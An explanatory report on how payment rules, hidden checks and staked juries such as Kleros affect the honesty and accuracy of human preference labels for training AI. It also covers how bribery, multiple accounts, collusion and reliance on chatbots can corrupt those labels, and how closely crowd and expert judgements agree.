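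Suppose raters choose A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A rater who prefers B on one question thinks a peer has a 35% chance of choosing it too. Under the peer truth serum, voting for B earns her 0.35/0.2 = 1.75 on average, and voting for A earns 0.65/0.8 = 0.81. Under plain matching, she would earn more by voting for A, 0.65 compared with 0.35. With two answers, the peer truth serum makes B the better vote whenever a peer's chance of choosing it exceeds its base rate, here 20%, while plain matching requires a chance above 50%.

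The rule works if preferring an answer makes a rater think others are more likely to choose it. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues call this condition "self-predicting". Plain matching requires a stronger condition, that a rater always thinks her own answer is the one a peer is most likely to give.

A developer using this rule for preference pairs has to decide what A and B stand for. If they are the left and right answers on a screen, in shuffled order, each has a base rate of 50%, so every match pays 2 and the rule is equivalent to plain matching. A and B must instead be defined by something that raters can use to guess each other's votes, such as length.

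In the earlier example, where the longer answer was better in 80% of pairs and a careful reading was right 75% of the time, every rater earned the most by voting for the longer answer. If they all voted honestly, the shorter answer would get 35% of the votes, and a rater whose reading favoured it would expect a peer's reading to agree with hers 46% of the time. Under the peer truth serum, she would earn 1.33 on average by voting honestly for the shorter answer and 0.82 by voting for the longer one. But the developer must know about the length cue in advance, and raters could still follow another cue, such as a confident tone.

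Coordination is a bigger danger if the base rates are fixed. With base rates of 80% for one option and 20% for the other, B, honest raters average 1.19 per question. If they all voted for B every time, each would earn 5 per question. Players in the candy experiment did much the same when matching on M&M's paid more than matching on gummy bears. The developer can remove this temptation by calculating the base rates from the votes it is paying for. If everyone votes for B, its base rate becomes 100% and a match pays only 1.

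### Subtracting the agreement that anyone could get

Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed another correction for popular answers in 2013, and Shnayder and colleagues extended it in 2016 to questions with more than two answers. Each rater judges several pairs. In the later version, called correlated agreement, a rater who faces two possible answers gains a point when her vote matches a peer's on the same pair. She loses a point when it matches the peer's vote on a different pair:

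average score = agreement on the same pair − agreement across different pairs

The rule pays each rater the numerator of kappa, which is how often her votes match a peer's on the same pairs minus how often they match on different pairs. With the 80/20 base rates above, two honest raters agree on 74% of pairs. Their votes on different pairs match 68% of the time because A is common, so an honest rater scores 0.06. A rater who always votes for A matches an honest peer 80% of the time, so she earns more than an honest rater under plain matching. But she also matches the peer's votes on different pairs 80% of the time, so she scores zero under this rule.

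An honest rater's average score of 0.06 is hard to distinguish from luck. It would be two standard errors above zero only after about 350 separate scores, which would take about 700 pairs if the operator used each pair once.

Scores under this rule also depend on how the operator records the votes. Raters who always choose the longer answer, who had a kappa of 1 in the earlier example, score 0.5 if the operator shuffles the order and records votes as left or right. If the operator records them as longer or shorter, the raters' votes match on different pairs as often as on the same pair, so they score zero. As with the peer truth serum, the developer has to know which habit to look for.

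All these rules reward honesty on average, but some raters care about more than their average pay. A rater may need to reach a target to get a bonus or be about to run out of money for deposits. Under the peer truth serum with 80/20 base rates, an honest rater gets the top payment of 5 on 7% of questions, while one who always votes for B gets it on 20%. A rater in either position might therefore always vote for B, even though it lowers her average pay.

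Zhang, Pennock and colleagues look for rules under which honesty is "stochastically dominant". This means that if everyone else is honest, an honest rater is at least as likely to reach any given score as she would be with any other strategy. Honesty is then her best choice whatever target she faces, as long as she prefers more money to less. One way to get this property is to enter raters in a lottery for a fixed prize, with a higher score giving a better chance of winning. But a single lottery makes pay depend heavily on luck, and splitting the questions into groups with a lottery for each only partly solves the problem.

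Their alternative, enforced agreement, fixes how many votes for each answer count towards a rater's pay. If the target is 50 votes for A and 50 for B, and a rater votes for A on 80 of 100 questions, the operator switches 30 of those votes, chosen at random, to B before comparing her votes with a peer's. The developer could still train on her original votes. With the same base rates as before, honest raters would match their peers on 54% of questions, and a rater who always voted for A would match on 50%. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues prove that honesty is stochastically dominant under this rule when there are two possible answers and raters' votes are positively correlated.

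They compared the rules by simulating votes based on two datasets, one on whether chemical compounds were suitable to make and one on the sentiment of tweets. In a simulation of 50 raters and 500 questions from the chemistry data, enforced agreement with a bonus for high scorers got a given level of effort for less money than any other rule. A lottery version of the peer truth serum made better use of the votes only when the two answers were almost equally common, as left and right would be after shuffling. The simulated raters did not have to understand the rule, but real raters might find it strange that an operator changes their votes before paying them.

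In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a rule specifically for preference pairs, called Acyclic Peer Agreement. Their model treats a rater's effort and honesty as separate choices. They hope to prove that the rule meets three conditions, including one about equilibria in which raters are uninformed. Without the proof, a developer has little reason to choose it over the older rules.

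### Checking raters against themselves

A developer can show each rater some pairs twice and check whether she repeats her choices, rather than compare her with other raters. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use this check to set pay. In their model, a rater judges some pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. If careful judgements come out the same 99% of the time, a rater who is careful on every pair repeats 99% of her choices. One who is careful on 80% of pairs repeats 89% (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5).

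Checking raters against an expert works less well when tastes differ. If 70% of people prefer one answer and an expert has the same 70% chance of choosing it, a careful rater agrees with the expert only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for one who answers at random. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated how many expert checks it would take to identify careless raters in four preference datasets, mostly using reward models to estimate how people's preferences were divided. In three of the datasets, reducing the errors to a reasonable level took roughly 100 to 500 checks per rater. A developer with the budget for that many checks could have the experts label the pairs instead.

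The developer can show raters some pairs twice and pay a fixed bonus to those who repeat enough of their choices, or pay in proportion to the share they repeat. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that if raters dislike risk, adding repeated pairs helps the developer more under proportional pay. As the number of repeated pairs n grows, the developer's loss from not seeing effort directly shrinks like 1/n under proportional pay and like 1/√(n log n) under a fixed bonus. Doubling the number of repeated pairs halves the loss under proportional pay but reduces it by only about a third under the bonus. The bonus does worse because a more precise test lets raters reduce their effort closer to the minimum needed to pass.

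This rule is weak because it assumes that careless raters choose at random. A rater who always picks the longer answer repeats 100% of her choices, so the rule would pay her slightly more than a careful rater. She can do this without anyone else's help. But a rater with unusual tastes loses nothing by reporting them.

### Hiding pairs with known answers

Known-answer questions can catch a rater who always picks the longer answer, if the shorter one is correct in some of them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend choosing pairs that have certain answers and look like the rest of the work. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident, and suggest that experts then check the selection. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model agreed with the existing labels on more than 90% of the tenth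 of pairs where it was most confident. Without the expert check, any bias in the reward model would carry over into the answer key.

In a trial on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, 90 people each read nine pairs of answers and judged which answer in each pair was safer. Two of the pairs were checks, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For 45 people, the checks were ordinary-looking pairs in which the safer answer was already known. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

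| Type of check | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: passed both checks | Accuracy on the other seven pairs: failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking pair with a known answer | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an added instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The ordinary-looking checks separated better raters from worse ones by 11 percentage points, compared with 7 for the instructions. With so few people, that 4-point difference could easily be chance. Everyone could earn the bonus, so we also can't tell from the trial whether it made anyone more accurate. The other seven pairs had fairly clear answers too, so the results are weak evidence of how these people would have judged two good poems.

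Two checks are too few to decide pay, because a rater guessing at random passes both a quarter of the time. With 20 checks and a pass mark of 16, a random guesser would pass 0.6% of the time, and a rater who is right on 95% of check pairs would pass 99.7% of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of checks, or up to a hundred, and warn that raters can exploit a small set. For example, raters who compare notes could work out which pairs keep appearing.

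A rater might also recognise the checks because they are easy. When two answers are hard to choose between, she can guess that her bonus doesn't depend on that pair and stop reading. Adding hard pairs to the checks would help, but the developer would need experts to decide which answer is better. The pharmacist from the earlier example would then have a reason to report the dangerous dose, since she would be matching an expert instead of the majority.

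### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) addresses cases where developers can't plant checks or repeat questions, such as when ChatGPT shows a user two answers to her own question and asks which she prefers. Cai and Li propose generating the two answers with models of unequal quality. If careful users prefer the stronger model's answer 74% of the time, an equally careful user would choose it in about 37 of 50 comparisons, while a user choosing at random would choose it in about 25. The method uses these totals to estimate how attentive each user is, without looking at the text of the answers. Engineers or experts need to judge only a few tens of pairs to estimate how often a careful user would prefer the stronger model's answer.

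This method filters labels and is not a payment rule, although Cai and Li suggest rewarding attentive users with points or badges. They simulated 400 users with 50 labels each. A reward model made the attentive choices, and the rest were random. They trained a language model directly on either all the labels or only those from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive, and measured how often its answers beat those of the untrained version.

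In the main experiments, filtering raised this win rate on one set of prompts from 63% to 67% under one assumption about how attentive users are, and from 58% to 64% under another. On another set, the win rate rose from 67% to 73% and from 67% to 68%. When the same model generated both answers, filtering made no difference, because attentive users and coin-tossers were equally likely to choose either answer.

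Real users might be careless in other ways. If they earned rewards for seeming attentive, they could learn to recognise the stronger model's style and vote for it every time. They would then look more attentive than an honest user who chooses it 74% of the time. The main version of the method also assumes that careful users all prefer the stronger model equally often. Someone who likes the weaker model's short answers could choose it half the time and seem to be choosing at random, so the filter would discard her labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when this assumption fails.

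### Choosing a rule

The table compares these rules with majority payment. The entries on collusion include habits that raters can learn without talking to each other.

| Rule | Extra cost | Ease of explanation | Answer key | Collusion | Minority views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority payment | None beyond the panel | Easy | None | Any shared cue works | Costly to report |
| Bayesian truth serum | A prediction for every pair, and large panels | Hard | None | Voting alike saves effort at no cost | Pays when they are more common than predicted |
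| Peer truth serum | Estimating base rates | Moderate | None | Profitable if base rates are fixed | Pays more for matching on a rare answer |
| Correlated agreement | Many pairs per rater | Moderate | None | Works through cues the operator does not record | Removes the advantage of common answers |
| Enforced agreement | Many pairs per rater | Hard | None | Works through cues the operator does not record | Removes the advantage of common answers |
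| Repeated pairs | Some extra labels | Easy | None | A fixed habit passes | No penalty |
| Hidden known answers | Building and replacing the checks | Easy | For the checks | Raters can share the checks | No penalty if the checks avoid questions of taste |
| Two unequal models | A second model and a few tens of expert labels | Moderate | Only an average win rate | Raters can learn the stronger model's style | May look like carelessness |

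The rules that compare raters with each other need no answer key, but they give little protection against a cue that the developer hasn't noticed. Ordinary people must also trust that honesty pays, even though the reason involves a logarithm or a base rate. The candy experiment suggests that a complicated payment table may confuse people. Telling raters that honesty pays best might work, but that would be true only if most other raters believed it too.

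Changing how votes are counted can also protect minorities. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes how Community Notes selects notes that add context to social media posts. Its model separates a note's general quality from the part of its ratings that reflects shared ideology. A note needs support from people who usually disagree, so the largest group can't choose it alone. Applied to AI answers, this method would favour those with broad appeal over those that a single group loves, but it can't tell the groups apart unless people vote sincerely.

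For questions of taste, hidden known-answer pairs and repeated pairs work better together than any of the peer rules. A rater who always picked the longer answer would pass the repeats, but she would fail half the known-answer checks if the shorter answer were right in half of them. A rater who picked at random would usually fail both. A rater who prefers unrhymed poems would have no reason to vote for rhymed ones under either check. At 50 cents a comparison, adding 50 known-answer pairs and 50 repeats to every 1,000 pairs would cost $50 per rater, or 10% more, plus the cost of preparing the checks. A developer that still wanted raters to put down a stake could take it from those who failed the checks instead of those who disagreed with the majority.

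## Staked juries in practice and how they are manipulated

A developer can choose the payment rule, but it can't stop an outsider from offering raters more money, or one person from signing up as several. In 2018, Kleros ran a public trial in which it offered a reward to anyone who got the wrong kind of picture past its jurors, and the trial gave it some evidence of how jurors respond to bribes.

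### A labelling job with money at stake

The trial asked jurors whether an image showed a "doge", the Shiba Inu dog of an internet meme. People submitted images to a list, others could challenge the submissions, and jurors with tokens at stake settled the challenges. Kleros rewarded anyone who got a cat onto the list. A yes-or-no question about a single image is closer to a preference label than a contract dispute is.

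Kleros' *Doges on Trial* reports 1,035 images by 23 October 2018, of which users challenged 135. Jurors cast 905 votes, 70% of them for "not doge", and earned 0.01 ether (Ethereum's currency) per vote. They were unanimous in 155 of 189 voting sessions (82%), counting each appeal as a separate session. Preference raters are unanimous much less often. If each pair of raters in a group of three agrees on 63% of comparisons, all three agree on only about 45%.

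Some of the unanimity may come from one person holding several votes. In the median session, 18.5 addresses had staked, and the one with the largest stake held 32% of the total stake. An address with that share would hold at least two of the three votes on 24% of panels. In a quarter of the sessions, the largest share was more than 46%.

Kleros did not compare the verdicts with an independent set of answers, but it did discuss eleven images that contained both a Shiba Inu and a cat. Under the court's written policy, the only question was whether an image contained a doge, so read literally, all eleven qualified. Two got onto the list in early August, and jurors rejected the other nine. Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* finds that jurors became less willing to vote "doge" on these images over time (p = 0.0013) and calls this a sort of precedent. The p-value is probably too small, because the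 72 votes came from a few dozen people and covered only 11 images. Still, the jurors seem to have settled on a rule that differed from the written one, and raters who see past results could do the same with a developer's guidelines.

Another submission was a portrait of Leonardo Loredan, a doge of Venice. A juror who knows Venetian history might accept it but expect the other jurors to reject it, so she is in the same position as the pharmacist who spots a dangerous dose. Some submitters wrote an explanation into the image. Loredan's portrait did better than that of Paolo Lucio Anafesto, whose caption included the words "Believed to be". Kleros concludes that evidence helps jurors reach informed verdicts, but two portraits are limited support for that conclusion.

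Kleros also calculated that a juror who always voted "not doge", with one vote in every case, would have lost 48.9 more deposits than she gained. A unanimous vote leaves no lost deposits to share, so she would have gained nothing from most of her correct votes and still lost deposits for her mistakes. But the calculation leaves out the fee of 0.01 ether, which she would have earned even when everyone agreed, so the trial doesn't show that lazy voting lost money overall.

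Jurors in the trial could see each other's votes as they came in. To check for copying, Kleros looked at 26 rounds with split votes. If the order of voting had been random, about 13 of the 35 losing votes would have come after the majority was settled. The actual number was 11, well within chance (p = 0.32), but 26 rounds are too few to rule out occasional copying. Most Kleros courts still leave votes visible. The Kleros FAQ lists hidden votes only in its General Court on one network and its Spanish General Court on two. In a 2026 update, Kleros reported that token holders had approved hidden votes for another court, but an error in the transaction blocked the change.

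### A small caseload and no error rate

Kleros had resolved almost 500 disputes by November 2020 and paid its jurors about $123,000, or roughly $250 per dispute. *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review from Kleros and two universities, puts the total at more than 1,500. That is less than a sixth of the number of pairs in MultiPref, a preference dataset discussed earlier. Kleros (2025) reports that the test version of its new system reached 100 cases in September 2025. Gangemi and Manzano Kharman reported in 2023 that Aragon Court, a rival that worked in much the same way, had settled fewer than 50 disputes. According to the review, Aragon Court is no longer maintained.

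Nobody seems to have published a study of Kleros's error rate since *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce* pointed out the lack of one in 2020. The 2023 review describes experiments on attacks but leaves open whether such systems can rule correctly and cheaply enough for small claims. George's figure of about 89% measures conformity rather than accuracy.

### Bribes that cost nothing when they work

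Suppose a company wants raters to prefer answer B because it recommends the company's product. It could pay them for each vote, but *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a cheaper method, which it credits to Andrew Miller. The company promises to pay raters who vote for B, but only if B loses, and offers slightly more than they would have earned by voting with the majority.

In the panel of three with stakes of 10, a rater who votes for B alone gives up the 3 she would have earned for agreeing and loses her 10. A promise of 14 more than covers the difference:

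| How the other two vote | Voting for A earns | Voting for B earns | Voting for B earns with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for A | 3 | −10 | 4 |
| One each | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Both for B | −10 | 3 | 3 |

With the bribe on offer, voting for B never pays less than voting for A. If all three raters see this, they all vote for B, B wins, and the company pays nothing.

The company does pay if only one rater accepts the bribe. Suppose each rater accepts 20% of the time and otherwise votes for A. The company wins 10% of the verdicts and pays an average of 5.4 per pair, or about 52 per verdict won. If raters accept 80% of the time, it wins 90% of the verdicts and pays an average of 1.5 per verdict won. The attack becomes cheaper the more raters expect each other to accept.

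Raters who trust each other can coordinate their votes to profit at the briber's expense. If two vote for A and one votes for B, they collect a total of 23 instead of the usual 9. They need a way to share the money and to stop anyone from switching votes, which is harder for strangers.

Some attackers in the doge trial tried to bribe jurors by writing in their images that they would share the reward with those who voted for them. These offers won few votes, probably because nothing forced the attackers to pay. Other attackers locked the money in smart contracts that would pay out automatically. Kleros' *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports that 33 of the 163 votes (20%) cast under these guaranteed bribes went to the attacker.

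Kleros calculates that so few votes would be extremely unlikely if holders of half the tokens were willing to accept a bribe (p < 0.000001). But the votes came from a small group, and eight of the ten jurors who voted at least twice in bribery cases voted the same way every time. Kleros acknowledges that its largest case was more like a census of the trial's jurors than a random sample, so the result is weak evidence about any other group.

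In that case, which went through six rounds, the attacker offered to pay only jurors in whichever round turned out to be the last. The attacker got 30 of 99 votes in the three rounds when jurors couldn't be sure the offer covered them, but only 24 of 122 in the final round, when they could be sure it did, even though a guarantee should have attracted more votes. Kleros suggests this happened because jurors wanted the project to succeed, found the offer too complicated, or didn't trust the attacker's code. Several jurors said the bribes were too small, and one who refused the smallest later accepted a larger one.

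Kleros's main defence is the appeal. One image backed by bribes won its first two rounds, but a community member appealed and it lost 0–14 in the third, where no bribe was offered. The possibility of an appeal also makes bribery more expensive, because the attacker has to promise each juror more than that juror could win on appeal as the "lone voice of reason". The money an attacker must set aside grows with the square of the panel's size. According to the 2023 review, these attacks are also much more expensive when the losers' deposits are shared out than when every winner gets a fixed reward.

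A panel that judges a preference pair once, with no appeal, loses most of this protection, and the bribed image's first two wins would have stood. The developer can also defend against bribery by keeping the votes and results on its own servers. A smart contract then can't verify who voted for B or whether B lost, so raters have to trust the briber to pay, as they did with the offers written on images. But raters may still be able to show a briber how they voted. Schuh points out that a juror in Accord can prove her vote by revealing it along with the random number that sealed it. A rater on a developer's website could photograph her screen, although she might change her vote afterwards if the website allowed it.

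Some systems pay voters in a token that should lose value if people discover that the votes are corrupt. *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, calls this a reasonable defence but argues that the basic scheme may be somewhat resistant to bribery even without it. The token would do little to protect preference labels, because outsiders rarely learn that a particular label is wrong.

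### A quarter of the votes on Polymarket

A wealthy participant may be able to change the outcome with their own votes, without bribing anyone. Polymarket is a website where people bet on events, and it uses a system called UMA to settle disputes about what happened. UMA accepts a proposed answer unless someone challenges it. After a challenge, holders of UMA's token vote, and their votes are weighted by how many tokens they hold. According to Schuh, in March 2025 one actor with about 25% of the voting power changed the outcome of a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April.

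A holder with a quarter of the votes still needs support from a third of the rest. If the other holders are evenly divided, the large holder's side wins with 62.5%. UMA also rewards voters for agreeing with the majority, so anyone who expects the large holder to vote a certain way has a reason to vote the same way.

In a token-weighted vote, every token cast counts towards the verdict. With a drawn panel, tokens affect only who is chosen to vote, and in Accord the members' votes then count equally. If the draw can pick the same person more than once, someone with 25% of the stake would hold a majority on 16% of panels of three and about 0.1% of panels of 31. If each person can have only one seat, no one can hold a majority alone.

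Small panels do have a weakness that token votes lack. If everyone else opposes her, a holder with 25% of the tokens always loses a token vote, but she would win about one in six verdicts by chance from panels of three where the same holder can fill more than one seat. This would matter for preference labels, because someone who wants to influence a reward model doesn't need to win any particular pair. She could vote for answers that mention her product whenever she is drawn, and some of those votes would decide the label.

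Schuh recommends using a jury only for disputes worth less than it would cost to control the jury, either by buying a majority of the stake or by bribing the jurors, whichever is cheaper. For a developer, the relevant value is what a biased model would be worth to the attacker, which could be far more than the 50 cents or so the developer pays for one comparison.

### Several accounts and private agreements

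One person with several accounts can profit without reading anything or caring which answer wins. If she holds two of the three seats on a panel, she can vote the same way with both and always form the majority. She earns 6 if the third rater agrees and 19 if he doesn't. The third rater loses his stake whenever he disagrees with her, however carefully he has read. According to the 2023 review, many peer-prediction rules assume that voters don't collude, but a person with several votes can coordinate them.

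If every account has an equal chance of being drawn, a person who controls 5% of the accounts will hold a majority on 0.7% of panels of three, and a person who controls 20% will hold one on 10%. Requiring a deposit from each account makes extra accounts more expensive to run, but she gets the money back if she keeps voting with the majority.

The usual defence is to check identities. An Accord pool can require a credential from an approved issuer, such as proof that the account belongs to a unique person. An attacker who wants ten accounts then needs ten credentials. Schuh acknowledges that this only moves the problem to the issuer, which may carelessly give one person several credentials. Even a careful issuer can't stop people from renting out their accounts after passing the check.

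Separate people can also coordinate their votes. Kyriakides and colleagues warn that this is a particular risk in specialised courts with few jurors. In the doge trial, half of the sessions had 18 or fewer staking addresses, few enough for everyone to join one chat group. A developer can make it harder to fix a particular verdict by recruiting a larger pool, hiding who is on each panel and keeping the votes secret until the count. However, raters can still agree on a voting rule before they know which pairs they will see.

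Even if the order of the answers is shuffled, raters can coordinate by using a rule based on the text, such as choosing the answer whose first word comes earlier in the alphabet. This rule produces perfect agreement, and someone who sees only the votes is unlikely to guess it. Hidden check pairs where the better answer is known would expose the rule, since it would choose the worse answer in about half of them. Raters could avoid detection by reading the easy pairs and using the alphabet only when the answers are hard to tell apart. The developer would then also need hard check pairs, and experts to label them.

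Raters can all use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, without coordinating. Hidden checks expose the shortcut only if it gives the wrong answer on some of them.

### Raters who consult the same chatbot

A chatbot is an especially convenient shortcut because it can read both answers and choose one in seconds. If all the raters get the same reply from the same chatbot, the panel is only as accurate as the chatbot, and a rater who notices a mistake has a reason not to vote against it, since raters are paid for agreeing with the majority. The developer would then be paying human wages for a chatbot's labels without knowing which chatbot produced them.

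A test on Kleros cases gives some idea of how chatbots might vote. Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean, all of Kleros, describe it in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, sends Kleros jurors some of its customers' complaints about matters such as unauthorised withdrawals and failed transfers. Ast and his colleagues gave 99 of these cases to AI models with the same decision rules the jurors had used.

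Of the 99 cases, ChatGPT 5.5 found for the consumer in 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The second number was reportedly closer to the jurors' own, which isn't given. Even if the jurors also found for the consumer 14 times, they may have done so in different cases. No one independently established the correct outcomes, so the test can't show whether the jurors or either model judged well. A program that always found for the company would have agreed with ChatGPT 5.5 in 96 cases and with Opus 4.7 in 85.

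The next version of Claude, Opus 4.8, judged the same 99 cases and agreed with Opus 4.7 on 88 of them (89%). Ten of the eleven changed verdicts went from the consumer to the company, and consumer wins fell from 14 to 5. The kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.37 because both versions usually found for the company.

In one of the changed cases, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022. The older version ruled for the customer because Lemon had produced no authentication evidence linking the customer to the charge. The newer version treated Lemon's defence as weak but still required the customer to prove the claim. If raters all moved from one version to the next, their standard of proof could change in the same way without any of them deciding to change it.

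Ast and his colleagues suggest using a panel of different models to average out their individual leanings, but this would not remove a leaning that the models share. ChatGPT and both versions of Claude found for the company at least 86% of the time. Without an answer key, nobody can tell whether they shared a bias or the company was usually right.

To catch raters who rely on chatbots, a developer could run popular chatbots on its pairs and look for raters whose votes match one of them unusually often. On easy pairs, careful people will choose the same answers as a good chatbot, so only the pairs that chatbots get wrong are informative. The developer could also use those pairs as hidden checks, but would have to replace them often because newer versions of the chatbots may not make the same mistakes. Blocking copy and paste on the rating website would slow some raters, but others could photograph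 the screen with a phone.

It is unclear how often Kleros jurors already let AI agents decide their votes. Kleros published instructions in 2026 that help AI agents use its system, but this doesn't show that jurors use agents this way. Kleros also advertises "90% User Retention" at Lemon on its website, but this is a company claim about whether customers stay, not whether the verdicts are right.

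### Staking in AI training

A few projects have used stakes or open crowds in AI training, but none appears to have tested whether paying a staked panel for agreement produces accurate preference labels. AIArena, a research project published in 2024, is a blockchain platform where participants contribute and evaluate AI models for rewards. Its developers ran it on a public test network, which is evidence that the software works but not that participants' judgements are correct.

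Crowd-SFT, a 2025 proposal, opens the fine-tuning of language models to a large crowd and awards points for useful contributions. In experiments measuring fairness between contributors, the points closely followed the Shapley value, a standard way to divide credit for a joint result. The method uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, and doesn't train a reward model on staked votes.

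Sapien, a data-labelling company, claims that stakes and peer review ensure quality. A developer could check this by submitting pairs whose answers it already knows. With 400 such pairs, it could estimate an accuracy of 75% to within about four percentage points. To find out whether the stake itself helped, it would need a second group of raters to judge the same pairs without staking anything.

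## How closely non-expert labels match those of experts

A developer without an answer key usually compares its raters with experts, but people use the word "expert" loosely. Model developers and labour platforms call anyone with a master's degree or doctorate in the subject an expert, according to *Expertise as Proxy*, Pota's study based on interviews with these workers. Platforms grant the title without explaining how, and can revoke it arbitrarily. In other studies, the experts are a developer's own researchers, graduate students with a search engine, or practising lawyers.

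The meaning of an agreement rate also depends on the number of choices. Two people who guess at random will agree half the time with two options, a third of the time with three and a quarter of the time with four. An agreement rate of 60% is therefore poor with two options but quite good with four.

### What developers reported

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reported one of the first comparisons. The researchers, at OpenAI, hired workers through Scale AI, a data-labelling company, to pick the best of four texts. On two of the tasks, writing a happy continuation of a story and summarising a Reddit post, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. They agreed with the workers on 38% of the stories and 46% of the summaries. Random guessing would produce 25% agreement. After subtracting that from each rate, the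 workers' agreement with the researchers was a bit over a third of the researchers' agreement with each other on stories, and three-fifths of it on summaries.

The workers had instructions and labelled examples, but for 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, a majority of three workers preferred the first three sentences of the original to a summary written by a person. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some workers mainly checked whether a summary copied its source, which is a quick way to make sure it is accurate.

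Later papers often give a range for agreement between raters. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) gives 60–75%, citing Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 paper on summarisation, among others. But the number of options affects how far 60% agreement is above chance. With four options it is nearly halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and with two it is only a fifth of the way. Quan's own annotators agreed 74% of the time on average.

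Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report, citing other papers, that OpenAI selected annotators who agreed with each other 76% of the time and that Anthropic found 63% agreement among its annotators. If the two options were equally common, these rates give kappas of 0.52 and 0.26. If one person in each of Anthropic's comparisons was a researcher at the company, the 63% would measure how well crowd workers matched the developer. Neither figure measures how well raters matched specialists in a subject such as medicine.

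### Experts and crowd workers on the same pairs

MultiPref is more useful because both groups labelled the same pairs. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowd workers and two experts with a graduate degree in the relevant field judged each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compares the two groups.

Raters could choose either answer or a tie, and the two experts gave different labels on 50.1% of pairs. About a quarter of MultiPref's labels are ties, so two people choosing at random in the same proportions would disagree on about 65% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues found similarly low agreement among all four raters. The weighted kappa, which counts near misses on the rating scale as partial agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

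The two experts split on half the pairs, where any "expert majority" depends on an arbitrary rule for breaking ties. Jha avoids this by using only the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers also agreed with each other. The groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group chose a winner and the other a tie. When both groups chose a winner, they therefore chose the same one at most 89% of the time.

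Jha considers 9.2% a minimum, since pairs on which each group is unanimous are probably easier than the rest. When he included every pair, breaking ties by various rules, the share with opposite winners ranged from 2.5% to 29.8%. That range is too wide to estimate how often a typical expert verdict would reverse a typical crowd verdict.

Groups of experts also disagree with each other. Jha made the same comparison on MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, between the researchers who built it and the 58 experts they recruited. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes the recruits as mostly graduate students. On 246 pairs where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time. MT-Bench and MultiPref contain different questions, but replacing one group of experts with another changed the winner about as often as replacing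 experts with crowd workers did in MultiPref.

The disagreements matter less if the goal is only to rank models. MultiPref's experts and crowd workers ranked its six models in the same order because many of their differences cancelled out. However, Jha estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change at least one model's rank 86% of the time. He also expects the disagreements to affect reward models more than rankings, because reward models learn from individual pairs, but he didn't train one.

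Replacing crowd workers with language models may not bring the labels closer to those of experts. Jha had three language models judge MultiPref pairs, and all three agreed with the crowd majority more often than with the expert majority, by 4 to 7 percentage points. This comparison excluded the 24% to 45% of pairs on which a model changed its choice when Jha reversed the order of the answers.

### Arena users and graduate students

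Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, compared votes by ordinary visitors to the Arena website with experts' labels. The unpaid visitors write their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models and vote. The study used 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. The experts were Berkeley graduate students who didn't know which model had written which answer and were told to check facts with a search engine. They spent three to five minutes on each battle.

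Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality because users and experts agreed 73% to 83% of the time. But GPT-4-Turbo was by far the stronger model, and two people can agree often just because both usually prefer it. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed, and how often they would have agreed by chance if each had chosen GPT-4-Turbo at the same rate but independently of the other.

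| Who was compared | Llama battles: actual | Llama battles: expected | GPT-3.5 battles: actual | GPT-3.5 battles: expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and first expert | 73% | 75% | 74% | 67% |
| User and second expert | 78% | 73% | 83% | 71% |
| First and second expert | 90% | 79% | 79% | 76% |

The expected figures treat every vote as a choice between the two models, so ties could change them slightly. In the Llama battles, users agreed with the first expert no more than they would have by chance. A program that always chose GPT-4-Turbo would have matched each expert on about 87% to 89% of these battles, more often than the users did. The users could tell which model was generally better but were poor at identifying the battles that the experts thought the weaker model had won.

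Users did better in the GPT-3.5 battles, where they matched the second expert more often than the first expert did. With so few battles, each percentage could easily be off by six or seven points.

In two newer arenas, experts again agreed with each other more than with the public. *VisionArena* (2024) collects votes on answers to questions about images. On 100 comparisons, excluding ties, its users agreed with experts (PhD students) 72% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. With ties included, the rates were 56% and 59%. *Can Large Models Fool the Eye?* (2025) asked people to compare AI-generated animations of moving bodies. The public agreed with two experts on 84% to 89% of comparisons, while the experts agreed with each other on about 95%. These experts were language-model researchers, so they had no special knowledge of how bodies move. They probably agreed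 more because they looked more carefully or had similar habits.

### How closely anyone could match an expert

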